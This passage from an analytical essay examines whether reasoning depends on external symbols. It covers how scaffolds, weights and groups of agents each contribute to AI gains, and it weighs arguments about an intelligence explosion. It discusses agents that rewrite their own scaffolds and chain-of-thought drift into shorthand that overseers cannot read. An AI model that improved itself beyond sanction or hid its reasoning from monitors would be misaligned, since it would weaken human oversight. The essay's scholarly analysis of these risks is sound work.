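These results count against the strong version of the 1986 proposal, which holds that formal reasoning always needs symbols, real or imagined. Bai's network multiplies without writing its steps, and looped models can improve their answers between tokens.

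These findings fit a weaker claim better, that a network usually needs intermediate results while it learns. Gradual removal and Coconut get these from written chains. The extra prediction task in Bai's experiment supplied them in another form, and practice on shorter sums may have a similar effect. Other sources are therefore possible, but written steps are the one people have in quantity. Someone could specify the useful totals for long multiplication by hand, but it's much harder to see how anyone would specify the useful steps in a legal argument or a new kind of proof.

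A network can learn a skill through external symbols and then use it without them. This makes the 1986 account more plausible, but it doesn't show that people internalise arithmetic in the same way.

### What writing still offers

A written result stays fixed while later steps use it, but a looped network keeps changing the state that stores its results. Later loops therefore overwrite correct deductions and can even undo a finished solution, which Liu (2026) calls "latent overthinking" in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. Liu addresses this by letting the network learn which earlier states to retain. With this addition, a model with 7 million weights solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. So a network can preserve results without writing them down, but designers have to build in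 that ability.

Written symbols are harder to replace when someone needs to check the work. Bai and colleagues could read the running totals from their network's activity only because they knew which totals to look for and trained a separate detector for each. Correcting a hidden state also requires knowing how that network represents the number, whereas anyone who can multiply can check and correct a written number such as 686.

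Other people and other models can also learn from a written solution. A network that has completely absorbed the steps gives the next learner only answers, and training on answers alone failed in the multiplication experiments. At least on simple tasks, one network can learn both to answer directly and to write out its steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of full, shortened and missing chains, and the same network could then do either, depending on a hint about how long the response should be.

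## Which part of a reasoning system improves?

A system that reasons by writing may start getting more multiplications right because training has changed its weights, because it is writing out more steps, because someone has given it a calculator or a better layout for the page, or because several copies of it are now checking one another's answers.

The unit of improvement is the part of a reasoning system whose change accounts for a gain. Two of the four candidates are the scaffold and the agent. A scaffold, or harness, is the prompts, tools, memory files, checks and control code around a model. An agent is a model whose scaffold lets it take actions, such as running a program.

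| Unit | What changes | How long the change lasts | How to copy it | Experiment that would credit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Connection strengths | Until the next training | Copy the weights into a network of the same design | Old and new weights in the same scaffold |
| Written reasoning | The text a model writes for one task | Usually until the task ends | Paste the text into another model's context | Same weights and scaffold, with more, fewer or altered steps |
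| Scaffold | Tools, memory, procedures, notation | Until someone edits or deletes it | Copy the files | Same weights in the old and new scaffolds |
| Group of agents | Number of agents, division of work, checks | As long as the arrangement | Start more copies under the same rules | One agent and many, with the same total computation |

A useful trick can move from one part of the system to another. A model might work it out in a chain of thought, save it to a file that later runs can read, and then learn it in training, after which it no longer needs the file.

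Other classifications differ slightly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to the model from changes to the scaffold, and describes scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, context and harness, and counts the coordination of several agents as part of the harness. It borrows an idea from Donald Norman, who also ran the coffee-cup experiment, that a shopping list replaces the task of recalling the items with the easier task of recognising them, without enlarging your memory. The group has its own row in the table because adding agents can improve a result while every agent stays the same. Hutchins made a similar point about ships' navigation teams.

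### Adding a memory

The simplest experiments change one piece of the scaffold and leave the model unchanged. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, limited how much of a conversation four GPT-5-class models could read, so that five facts they needed were no longer in their context. The models recalled none of them. When given a searchable store they could write to, they recalled an average of 3.6 to 4.8 facts, depending on the model.

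The models also recalled all five facts without a store when the researchers told them to repeat the facts in every reply, so the same gain can come from the scaffold or from the written text. But a model has to process the repeated facts again at every turn. By turn 25, a version of the store that rejected duplicate entries required less processing than repetition for every model.

Even the speed of a scaffold can change what a system achieves. In another test, Khan and Lipizzi gave agents a fixed amount of time per turn to check whether they had already done something. With a store that answered almost instantly, the agents repeated none of 12 actions. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, they didn't have time for a single lookup and repeated an average of 7.2.

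### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and repeats these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
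2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The model's weights never changed. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on a sample of real software tasks from the SWE-bench test, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

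One new feature was a tool for viewing and replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best. Making several attempts also produces more written reasoning per task, so the improvement is due entirely to the scaffold only if the original agent would have gained little from the same amount of extra writing.

The archive also helped. When the system instead always continued from its latest working agent, one bad change made later progress harder, and the final agents were worse. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

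Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe the same kind of search more formally:

H* = argmax_H E[ r(τ, x) ]

Here x is a task, τ is the record of everything a fixed model does on that task inside scaffold H, and r is the score. H* is the scaffold with the highest expected score. A coding agent searches for H* by proposing scaffolds, testing them and reading the results.

The gains varied widely. In a text classification test, the best scaffold the search found brought OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much context. For olympiad-level mathematics, the search produced a scaffold that looks up similar problems in a collection of half a million solved ones. It raised the average accuracy of five models by 4.7 points, while ordinary keyword search raised it by 3.4.

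TerminalBench-2 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 76.4% of them with the new scaffold, 74.7% with one of the hand-designed scaffolds the search had started from, and 58.0% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so some of the new scaffold's gain may not carry over to other work.

The coding agent did much better when it could read complete logs. In the text classification search, the median scaffold scored 34.6% when the agent could see only the code and scores of earlier attempts, 34.9% when it also had summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the complete logs. Complete logs, like the written working in the 1986 account, can be useful in ways nobody planned, because they keep details that did not seem important at the time and that a summary would omit.

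*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the system also edit the part that proposes improvements. The system's score for predicting which papers a conference accepted rose from 0 to 0.71, but this exaggerates the gain because the original agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. Its score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the part that proposes improvements couldn't change, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21.

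The researchers then moved parts of these systems to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. With 50 attempts, a transferred improver raised the score by 0.62, even though it started from the original task-solving agent. A transferred task-solving agent with the original improver gained only 0.10. The improvers had written a program for tracking scores and kept notes on which changes had worked, both useful for any task. But after 200 attempts, a system that started from scratch reached 0.61, compared with 0.64 for one with a transferred improver. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the main benefit may have been a faster start.

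### Where the scaffold's knowledge comes from

Freezing the weights shows which part changed, but the knowledge in the new scaffold may have come from another model's weights. In Lee's experiments, Opus 4.6 wrote the scaffolds that GPT-OSS-120B used, and could have included knowledge from its own training.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies this kind of transfer. Other models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and its average accuracy on four sets of questions rose from 0.488 to 0.763. All 57 runs with a scaffold scored higher than the model did without one. With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini also beat the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four sets. The score reached 1.00 on one set, but that set allowed a reasoning shortcut that a scaffold could apply every time, so a scaffold that used it contained part of the solution.

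The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run is better evidence of self-improvement than its Polyglot run, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both rewrote the scaffold and used it. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the scaffold, but OpenAI's o3-mini used it to do the exercises. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) also doesn't rely on a stronger model to edit the scaffold. It trains a model with 8 billion weights both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold, so the weights change as well as the scaffold. Its results on text classification are comparable to those of Meta-Harness.

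Better weights can also make it possible to improve a scaffold. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents became much more capable. Researchers who ran an experiment with frozen weights would attribute the whole gain to the scaffold, even if an older model could not have found the improvement.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights

In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised the scaffold around GPT-OSS-120B until the scores stopped rising, then switched to training the model with reinforcement learning. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

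| Task | Start | New scaffold | New scaffold and weights | Scaffold's share of the gain | Weights' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% | 36% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% | 99% |
| Filling gaps in gene activity data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% | 20% |

The scaffold's and the weights' shares of the improvement depend on how we measure success. The chip program's score is 1,500 divided by its running time in microseconds. This time fell from about 14,300 to 12,483 with the new scaffold, and then to 1,017 with the new weights. The scaffold accounts for 1% of the gain in score but 14% of the time saved.

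They also depend on the order of the changes. If S(w, h) is the score with weights w and scaffold h, and 0 and 1 stand for old and new, the table divides the gain like this:

S(w₁, h₁) − S(w₀, h₀) = [S(w₀, h₁) − S(w₀, h₀)] + [S(w₁, h₁) − S(w₀, h₁)]

The first bracket is the gain from the scaffold, and the second is the gain from the weights. Dividing the total gain in the other order requires S(w₁, h₀), the score of the trained model in the original scaffold, which Hebbar and colleagues don't report. If that score were 60% on the criminal cases, we would attribute 46.5 points to training and 10.1 to the scaffold, even though the system's first and final scores would be unchanged. The rewards during training on that task also came from the test cases, so part of the last 20 points might disappear on new cases.

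In the gene task, the trained model added two lines of code that the scaffold search had never produced. They round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative values, because the data are counts. Hebbar and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that scaffold edits can't reach. But although this run needed new weights to find the idea, anyone can now use it by pasting those two lines into the original scaffold. The chip program also runs without the model that wrote it.

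### Do scaffolds carry over to other models?

A better scaffold is much more valuable if it also works with the next model. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also outperformed the original agent when run with other models. With o3-mini, it solved 33% of the software problems, compared with 23% for the original. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5%, compared with 19%.

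*MemoHarness* (2026) reports a similar result for a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex. All six other models tested scored higher with it on command-line tasks, with gains from 0.038 for GPT-4.1 to 0.233 for GLM-5.

*Reinforcement Building* (2026) reports less encouraging results for software security tasks. A scaffold built for one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. It raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5 points, because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked, but a scaffold built for Gemma raised it by 32.2 points. It seems likely that a scaffold contains both general methods and adjustments to one model's behavior, and that only the general methods transfer to other models.

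Differences in scaffolds also make it difficult to compare weights. *Mingbird* (2026) describes one study in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points, and another in which it reversed the ranking of models. If two companies test their models in different scaffolds, we can't tell from the scores which has the better weights.

Newer models make some scaffolds unnecessary. The eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues put in PaLM's prompt were a simple scaffold, and models have since learned through reinforcement learning to write out steps without them. The control code around a model can handle backtracking (returning to an earlier step when a line of reasoning fails), or the model can do it in its own chain of thought.

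There may be limits to how much of a scaffold's work a model can absorb. A scaffold calls a model many times, using earlier answers to determine what to ask next. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model that can carry out each step of this procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure. To do it all without the scaffold, the model may need to be larger or to write more reasoning steps.

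A newer model can also gain more from a scaffold developed with an older one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points from the agent developed with its predecessor, while the predecessor gained 30. The two models scored about the same in the original agent, so that agent was probably limiting the newer model. *MemoHarness* suggests that stronger models may benefit less from a scaffold, but its figures show no clear pattern. The best of the seven models gained 0.084, and so did a model that had started far lower.

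### Inventing a notation

Notation is the hardest part of a scaffold to account for. It is external and lasting, but it only helps a reader who has learned it, so its usefulness also depends on the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues (1986) thought inventing a notation might be the highest human intellectual ability. To match it, a machine would have to produce a way of representing a problem that it hadn't inherited and that made the problem easier.

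In *Self-Communicating Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Develop External Number Representations*, Sabathiel, Petruzzellis and colleagues (2022) gave a small network the chance to do this. The network has no memory of its own. Its inputs are a display, a strip of ten squares that it can mark or clear, and the position of its "finger" on the strip. In one version, a shape flashes on the display up to nine times. Then everything except the strip goes blank, and the network has to give the number of flashes. It gets a reward only if the number is right.

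Since the network has no memory of the flashes, it has to record them and read the record back. This is a very simple form of the loop proposed in 1986. The trained networks made roughly one mark per flash, much like a person keeping a tally.

When the network saw all the objects at once, it learned a separate pattern of marks for each number, but the patterns were not systematically related, so nobody could have worked out from them how to write ten. When the network had a simple abacus, with beads that it could only slide, it represented the numbers in order along the row. It also needed less training to master numbers above five. As with the coffee cups, the object's constraints helped, because adding one took the same kind of movement each time.

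The network invented the marks in a limited sense. It discovered which marks to make, but the researchers supplied the strip, the finger, the possible movements, the number words and training that started with small numbers.

*Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that developed number words by communicating with each other. The agents' number systems resembled human ones and were nearly as efficient as possible. The study left open whether agents could also develop a recursive system, which builds large numerals from smaller ones, as in "three hundred and forty-three". Written long multiplication depends on a similar reuse of digits, in which a 3 can mean three or three hundred depending on its position.

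The tools that language models write for themselves are far more complicated, but they contain less new notation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tool and the score tracker in *Hyperagents* are new and reusable, but both are written in ordinary code, and the system in *Hyperagents* kept its notes in English. So far, such tools mostly provide new ways to use existing notation. In the 1986 account, new notations usually arise as modified versions of old ones, so a machine notation might start this way.

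Language models sometimes depart from ordinary language in their chains of thought. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure such drift as

LD(π) = Eₓ[ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

P is the probability that a person would write a given chain and answer in response to prompt x, and π is the probability that the model would. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two agree and grows as the model gives human writing lower probability. If training rewards only the final answer, the chain can change without affecting the reward, so drift has no upper limit. Training on a fixed set of written solutions limits drift because the model has to keep giving those solutions high probability.

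To see whether drift occurs in practice, they trained three small models on school word problems, either by having them imitate written solutions or by rewarding correct answers. They then showed other small models part of each chain, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer the chain would reach. Reward training made Llama's and Gemma's chains harder to follow but made almost no difference for Qwen, which could solve many of the problems before training. This fits their idea that drift comes with learning something new.

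The language apparently drifted in a different direction in each training run. Llama models from separate reward-training runs had more trouble following one another's chains than models trained by imitation did, and the same was true of Gemma. The odd language may still help the model that writes it. Sullivan and Koller cite a study by Jose in which removing the unreadable parts of leading models' chains considerably reduced the models' performance. But unlike a notation that others can learn, a private shorthand spreads only with the weights of a model that can read it.

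Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the chain of thought, so this result doesn't show that better reasoning must become less readable. A model with the highest possible reward gives all its probability to the best answer, which makes its drift infinite even if its chain of thought is in perfect English.

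### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest published example of a reasoning system at work is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can, in the version of the problem with a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, with a model that the public can't use.

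According to OpenAI's figures, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. The publicly released GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

Because Lean checked the proof, mathematicians can be confident that it is correct without trusting the agents or reading 130 billion tokens. The account doesn't show that formal checking helped the agents find the proof, since the final formalisation came after they had it.

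The new weights probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and says that a sharp improvement in its performance was one reason for starting the project. But the account includes no run of Astra on the same problem with the same scaffold and as many agents, which would show how much the new weights contributed.

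The group clearly saved time. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens, or 41 per second. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed about 100 years to write as much. We don't know how much of the text was necessary, since many agents may have repeated one another's work or followed ideas that failed. A hundred agents might have found the same proof in a few weeks, or might never have found it. The published figures don't separate the effect of having many agents from the effect of writing so much, and they give even less information about the scaffold that divided the work and passed messages between agents.

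Some of the credit belongs to people outside the system. OpenAI began the work after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, so people chose the target and had reason to think a solution was within reach. According to Scientific American, an approach to making the equations break down came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had taken up that approach about a year earlier with the help of Anthropic's models, and in August they used it to prove a similar result for the simpler Euler equations. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. The agents also used calculus notation and the Lean language, both created by people, and the published account doesn't describe any new notation of the agents' own.

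## What does this imply for takeoff?

In the simplest picture of an intelligence explosion, an AI system improves its own network, and the better network then finds further improvements. If reasoning also depends on things outside the network, this picture leaves out some of what has to change. A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. The ability to reason formally belongs to a network together with its symbols and the practices for using them, such as long multiplication, proof and peer review.
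2. Many people built up those symbols and practices over centuries.
3. A network that rewrites itself changes only one part of this system.
4. The parts that stay the same limit how much the whole can improve.
5. So a network that improves itself will not produce an explosion on its own.

Rumelhart and his co-authors did not discuss takeoff, but they thought that people get nearly all their notations from their culture. The doubtful part of the argument is how tight the limit is. One part of a system can matter a great deal even if other parts matter too. After Hebbar and colleagues had gained all they could from a new scaffold, training new weights still made their chip program 12 times as fast.

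The argument also rests on the assumption that a self-improving system won't change its tools and notations. But the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its scaffold while its weights stayed fixed. So the sceptic has to show that symbols and practices will keep improving slowly even when machines are improving them.

### Intelligence outside the head

The AI researcher François Chollet made an early version of the argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, in which he describes the brain as one piece of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thinks our environment currently limits our intelligence more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence lies in our civilisation.

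For example, a Roman with the brain of a modern mathematician would have found CCCXLIII × DCCCXXII much harder to work out on a page than we find 343 × 822, because Roman numerals have no place-value columns.

According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to keep growing with civilisation and AI, but linearly, because he thinks other scientific achievements have grown that way. This is a stronger claim than the one about culture, and whether it holds depends on what we measure. The computing power a dollar buys has grown exponentially, by about half every year for six decades. Someone could argue that computers' usefulness has grown at a steadier pace, but there is no agreed scale for usefulness.

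Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, start from a similar view of intelligence but reach a different conclusion. They do expect an explosion, but a plural and social one. On their account, earlier explosions came from new ways of thinking together rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy as a whole.

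Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to involve billions of people and, eventually, trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem can already copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck could start its own group, which would dissolve once it solved the subtask. Evans and colleagues therefore want people to work as hard on institutions for agents as on the agents themselves. A court, for example, works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

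Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They say that simulated discussion accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems, citing a study by Kim, Lai and colleagues that two of them co-wrote. But the study's experiments didn't separate the effect of discussion from that of extra searching and checking. The history also doesn't show that brains were unimportant. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees also live in groups but have never invented writing.

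Evans and colleagues' argument gives little support to the view that takeoff will be slow. They offer no timescale, and new forms of organisation could spread quickly among agents that can copy themselves. Chollet thinks civilisation keeps progress steady, whereas Evans and colleagues think it is where the next jump will happen.

### The classic case

The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 (reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, with the opening of Chollet's essay). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine "could design even better machines", and each of them could do the same. The philosopher David Thorstad names Ray Solomonoff, David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among the idea's later defenders.

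Good defined his machine as better than any one person at all intellectual work, which includes inventing notations, tools and institutions. That answers part of the sceptical argument. But such a machine might still add little to what millions of researchers do together, unless there were many copies of it.

Even if each machine can design a better one, an explosion doesn't follow, because the improvements might get smaller or take longer. Bostrom made this explicit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

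rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a system starts at level 1 and its first doubling takes a year. What happens next depends on how both quantities change as the level rises:

| Effort | Difficulty | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
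|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the level | Grows with the level | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Grows with the level | Stays the same | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Grows with the square of the level | Stays the same | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

In the top row, the system improves itself continually, yet its growth is linear, as Chollet predicts. The middle row shows exponential growth. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so the level would become infinite at the end of the second year. Effort could grow this fast if better AI systems were both more skilled and cheaper to run, since a company could then run more of them.

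*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls this last pattern hyperbolic growth. It adds that in finite systems something normally slows such growth long before it becomes infinite, so the curve becomes S-shaped. Nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. Growth that levelled off at a thousand times today's ability would still look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

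Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet almost sentence by sentence in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The reply is fair but incomplete. Better brains made it possible to have a culture worth inheriting, but people had those brains for a very long time before they invented place-value numerals.

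Yudkowsky also mentioned how fast Go programs had improved without rewriting themselves. He was probably thinking of AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone, with no record of human games, and within three days was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It didn't need the practices that Go players had built up over centuries. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own training data and score it. Much of mathematics now has this advantage too, thanks to proof checkers such as Lean, but most science doesn't.

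### Practices at machine speed

Human practices change slowly partly because people learn slowly. Children need years to master the times tables, and Hindu-Arabic numerals took centuries to replace Roman ones in Europe. A language model's symbols are already digital, so in an afternoon an agent can write a new procedure, try it on a thousand problems, keep it if the scores rise, and send the file to every other agent.

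Genewein and colleagues describe two routes by which AI could improve itself in this way. The genetic route changes the code and hardware designs of AI systems. The memetic route, which they compare to human culture, works through anything a system produces that saves effort later, such as a tool, a proof or an entry in a scratchpad. They add that the genetic route could matter far more for AI than it has for people since our species appeared, because AI systems have quick and precise access to their own code.

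This is a good reply to the claim that practices must improve slowly, but it doesn't establish how quickly machines can find practices worth copying. So far, agents that rewrite their scaffolds have produced nothing comparable to place-value numerals.

Testing can also be slow. An agent needs only seconds to test a way of searching files, but to test a new method of training large models, it has to train some models. Testing a new rule for reviewing research might take years.

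Mistakes spread as easily as good ideas. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Formal proofs, which OpenAI had supplied for many of the results, would catch such an error automatically. In fields without proof checkers, people may have to spend more of their time checking results as AI systems produce more of them.

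### A ceiling for a frozen model

A system whose weights are fixed may still progress if its scaffold keeps improving. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) represents such a system as S = (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the changeable scaffold, and compares it to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while the workshop improves.

Their system revises a draft, such as a computer program, in rounds. Each draft z has a quality V(z) between 0 and 1, and ηₜ is the gain in round t. If no draft can score above some ceiling B, the gains can't add up to more than the room below it:

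η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(z₀)

If the first draft scores 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.9, for example, all future gains can total at most 0.5, so individual gains must shrink towards zero.

To apply this to a frozen model, the researchers assume that a new scaffold can put better drafts within reach while W stays the same. For instance, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check changes it couldn't check before. They also assume that each W has an ultimate ceiling that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. A system with frozen weights therefore levels off eventually, but it may improve quickly, and even accelerate, before then. The researchers conclude that safety audits should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

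They call their central result a "stationarity dichotomy" because it also has an unbounded case. If the scaffold expands enough that every round adds at least a fixed amount, quality "grows without bound". But the quality score V can't exceed 1. A draft that starts at 0.4 and gains 0.05 a round reaches 1 after 12 rounds and can't improve further. The unbounded case therefore can't occur on the scale the researchers use, and their proof only shows that a capped score can't keep rising by a fixed amount. They acknowledge that an open-ended goal would have no fixed maximum.

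An explosion would need a measure without a cap, such as the length of the longest task a system can finish. Such a measure also allows a third case, between the other two. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any limit. It takes 83 rounds to pass 5 and 12,367 to pass 10. So shrinking gains are not in themselves evidence of a ceiling, although growth this slow might feel like one in practice.

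The ceiling for a frozen model could also be very high, since a transformer with no limit on writing can in principle carry out any computation. A capable enough model could even write a program that trains a better model. I would count that as the system acquiring new weights rather than as an improvement to the scaffold. With that definition, it is reasonable to assume a ceiling, but we can infer little from this about how soon a system would reach it.

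### What the coding data show

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested coding agents on 55 real software problems, with up to four rounds for each. Half of the agents ran on Claude Sonnet and half on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. The average gain per round fell like this:

| Model | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

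The average gain may have fallen because the agent was approaching a ceiling, but it would have fallen anyway, because the program stopped working on each problem once the agent had solved it and counted later gains as zero. The problems left unsolved were also the harder ones.

The researchers also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. The same was true of 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, when humans did the programming. People generally make large changes first and polish afterwards, so this pattern isn't evidence of a limit specific to AI.

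The choice of model made a large difference. Sonnet solved 85–89% of the problems and Haiku 44–49%, where a problem counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The information agents received about their previous attempt had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to rule one out. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite a system by Xue and Yang in which a model designs its own improvement process as it runs. This system did better than more rigid methods with a strong model, but worse with a medium one, which suggests that a flexible scaffold is sometimes worth using only with better weights.

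The experiment that would test their hypothesis is one they describe but did not run. It keeps the model fixed and compares four scaffolds:

- no tools
- the ability to run tests
- the ability to search the code as well
- the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds

Every agent would complete every round, even after solving the problem. The researchers would then count how many problems each scaffold solves within a given number of attempts. A better scaffold has extended what the model can do if it solves problems that the others never solve, but has only saved time if all four eventually solve the same problems. The hypothesis predicts that only agents that can write new tools will keep solving new problems within a run.

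### Thirty workers from one family

The same data bear on the idea of a social explosion. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues treated their agents as a group of 30 workers and asked how well the group would do by majority vote. Every round had at least one problem that none of the 30 solved. The vote would have failed on 23 of the 55 problems (42%), which is no better than the average worker's failure rate of 36%.

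Voting helps only if the workers fail on different problems, and these workers all ran on models from one company, with similar instructions. Half of them used the weaker model, Haiku, so the vote failed on any problem that every Haiku worker got wrong, even if every Sonnet worker got it right. Voting among 30 copies of Sonnet would have looked better. The result is a warning about groups of near-copies, and the researchers say it doesn't show how a group from several companies would do.

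They also prove that, on a single problem, choosing the best of several answers can't beat the best answer that any one worker could give. Over many problems, a group can still do better than its best member, because other members may solve problems that the best one can't. The proof also leaves out much of what a research group does, such as exchanging partial results. Agents that do this, as the 10,000 that worked on Navier–Stokes did, might produce something that none of them could have produced alone.

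Human institutions benefit from having people who know different things and make different mistakes. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of copies that differ only in their prompts or contexts can benefit in the same way. If copies gain little, a social explosion would need many kinds of model, or people, or some way for copies to become specialists.

### The slowest part

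The sceptical argument doesn't need a fixed ceiling. A part that can't speed up is enough to limit the whole. Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days. For 30 of them, researchers wait for training runs, chips or results from the outside world, which they can't hurry. The other 70 days go on reading, coding and analysis. If AI does that work ten times as fast, it takes 7 days. The project then takes 37 days, so it runs 2.7 times as fast:

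speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s) = 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.7

Here f is the share of the time that can't be sped up, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

| Share that can't speed up | Rest 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
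| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a 100-day project includes 30 days of waiting for experiments, and AI speeds up only the other work. Making that work ten times as fast shortens the project to 37 days, but making it a hundred times as fast only shortens it to about 31. The amount of waiting matters much more, so researchers have a strong reason to reduce it. They can run smaller experiments, choose them better or buy more chips. According to the estimate that Genewein and colleagues use, algorithmic progress already cuts the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third of the previous year's level. If AI speeds up that progress too, the share of time that was fixed will shrink.

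The fixed share in a real laboratory is hard to know. Epoch AI, a research group, has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Ratings like these can show which tasks lag behind, but to estimate the fixed share we would also need to know how long each task takes and which others have to wait for it.

People can also choose to develop AI more slowly. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

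### Can AI do AI research yet?

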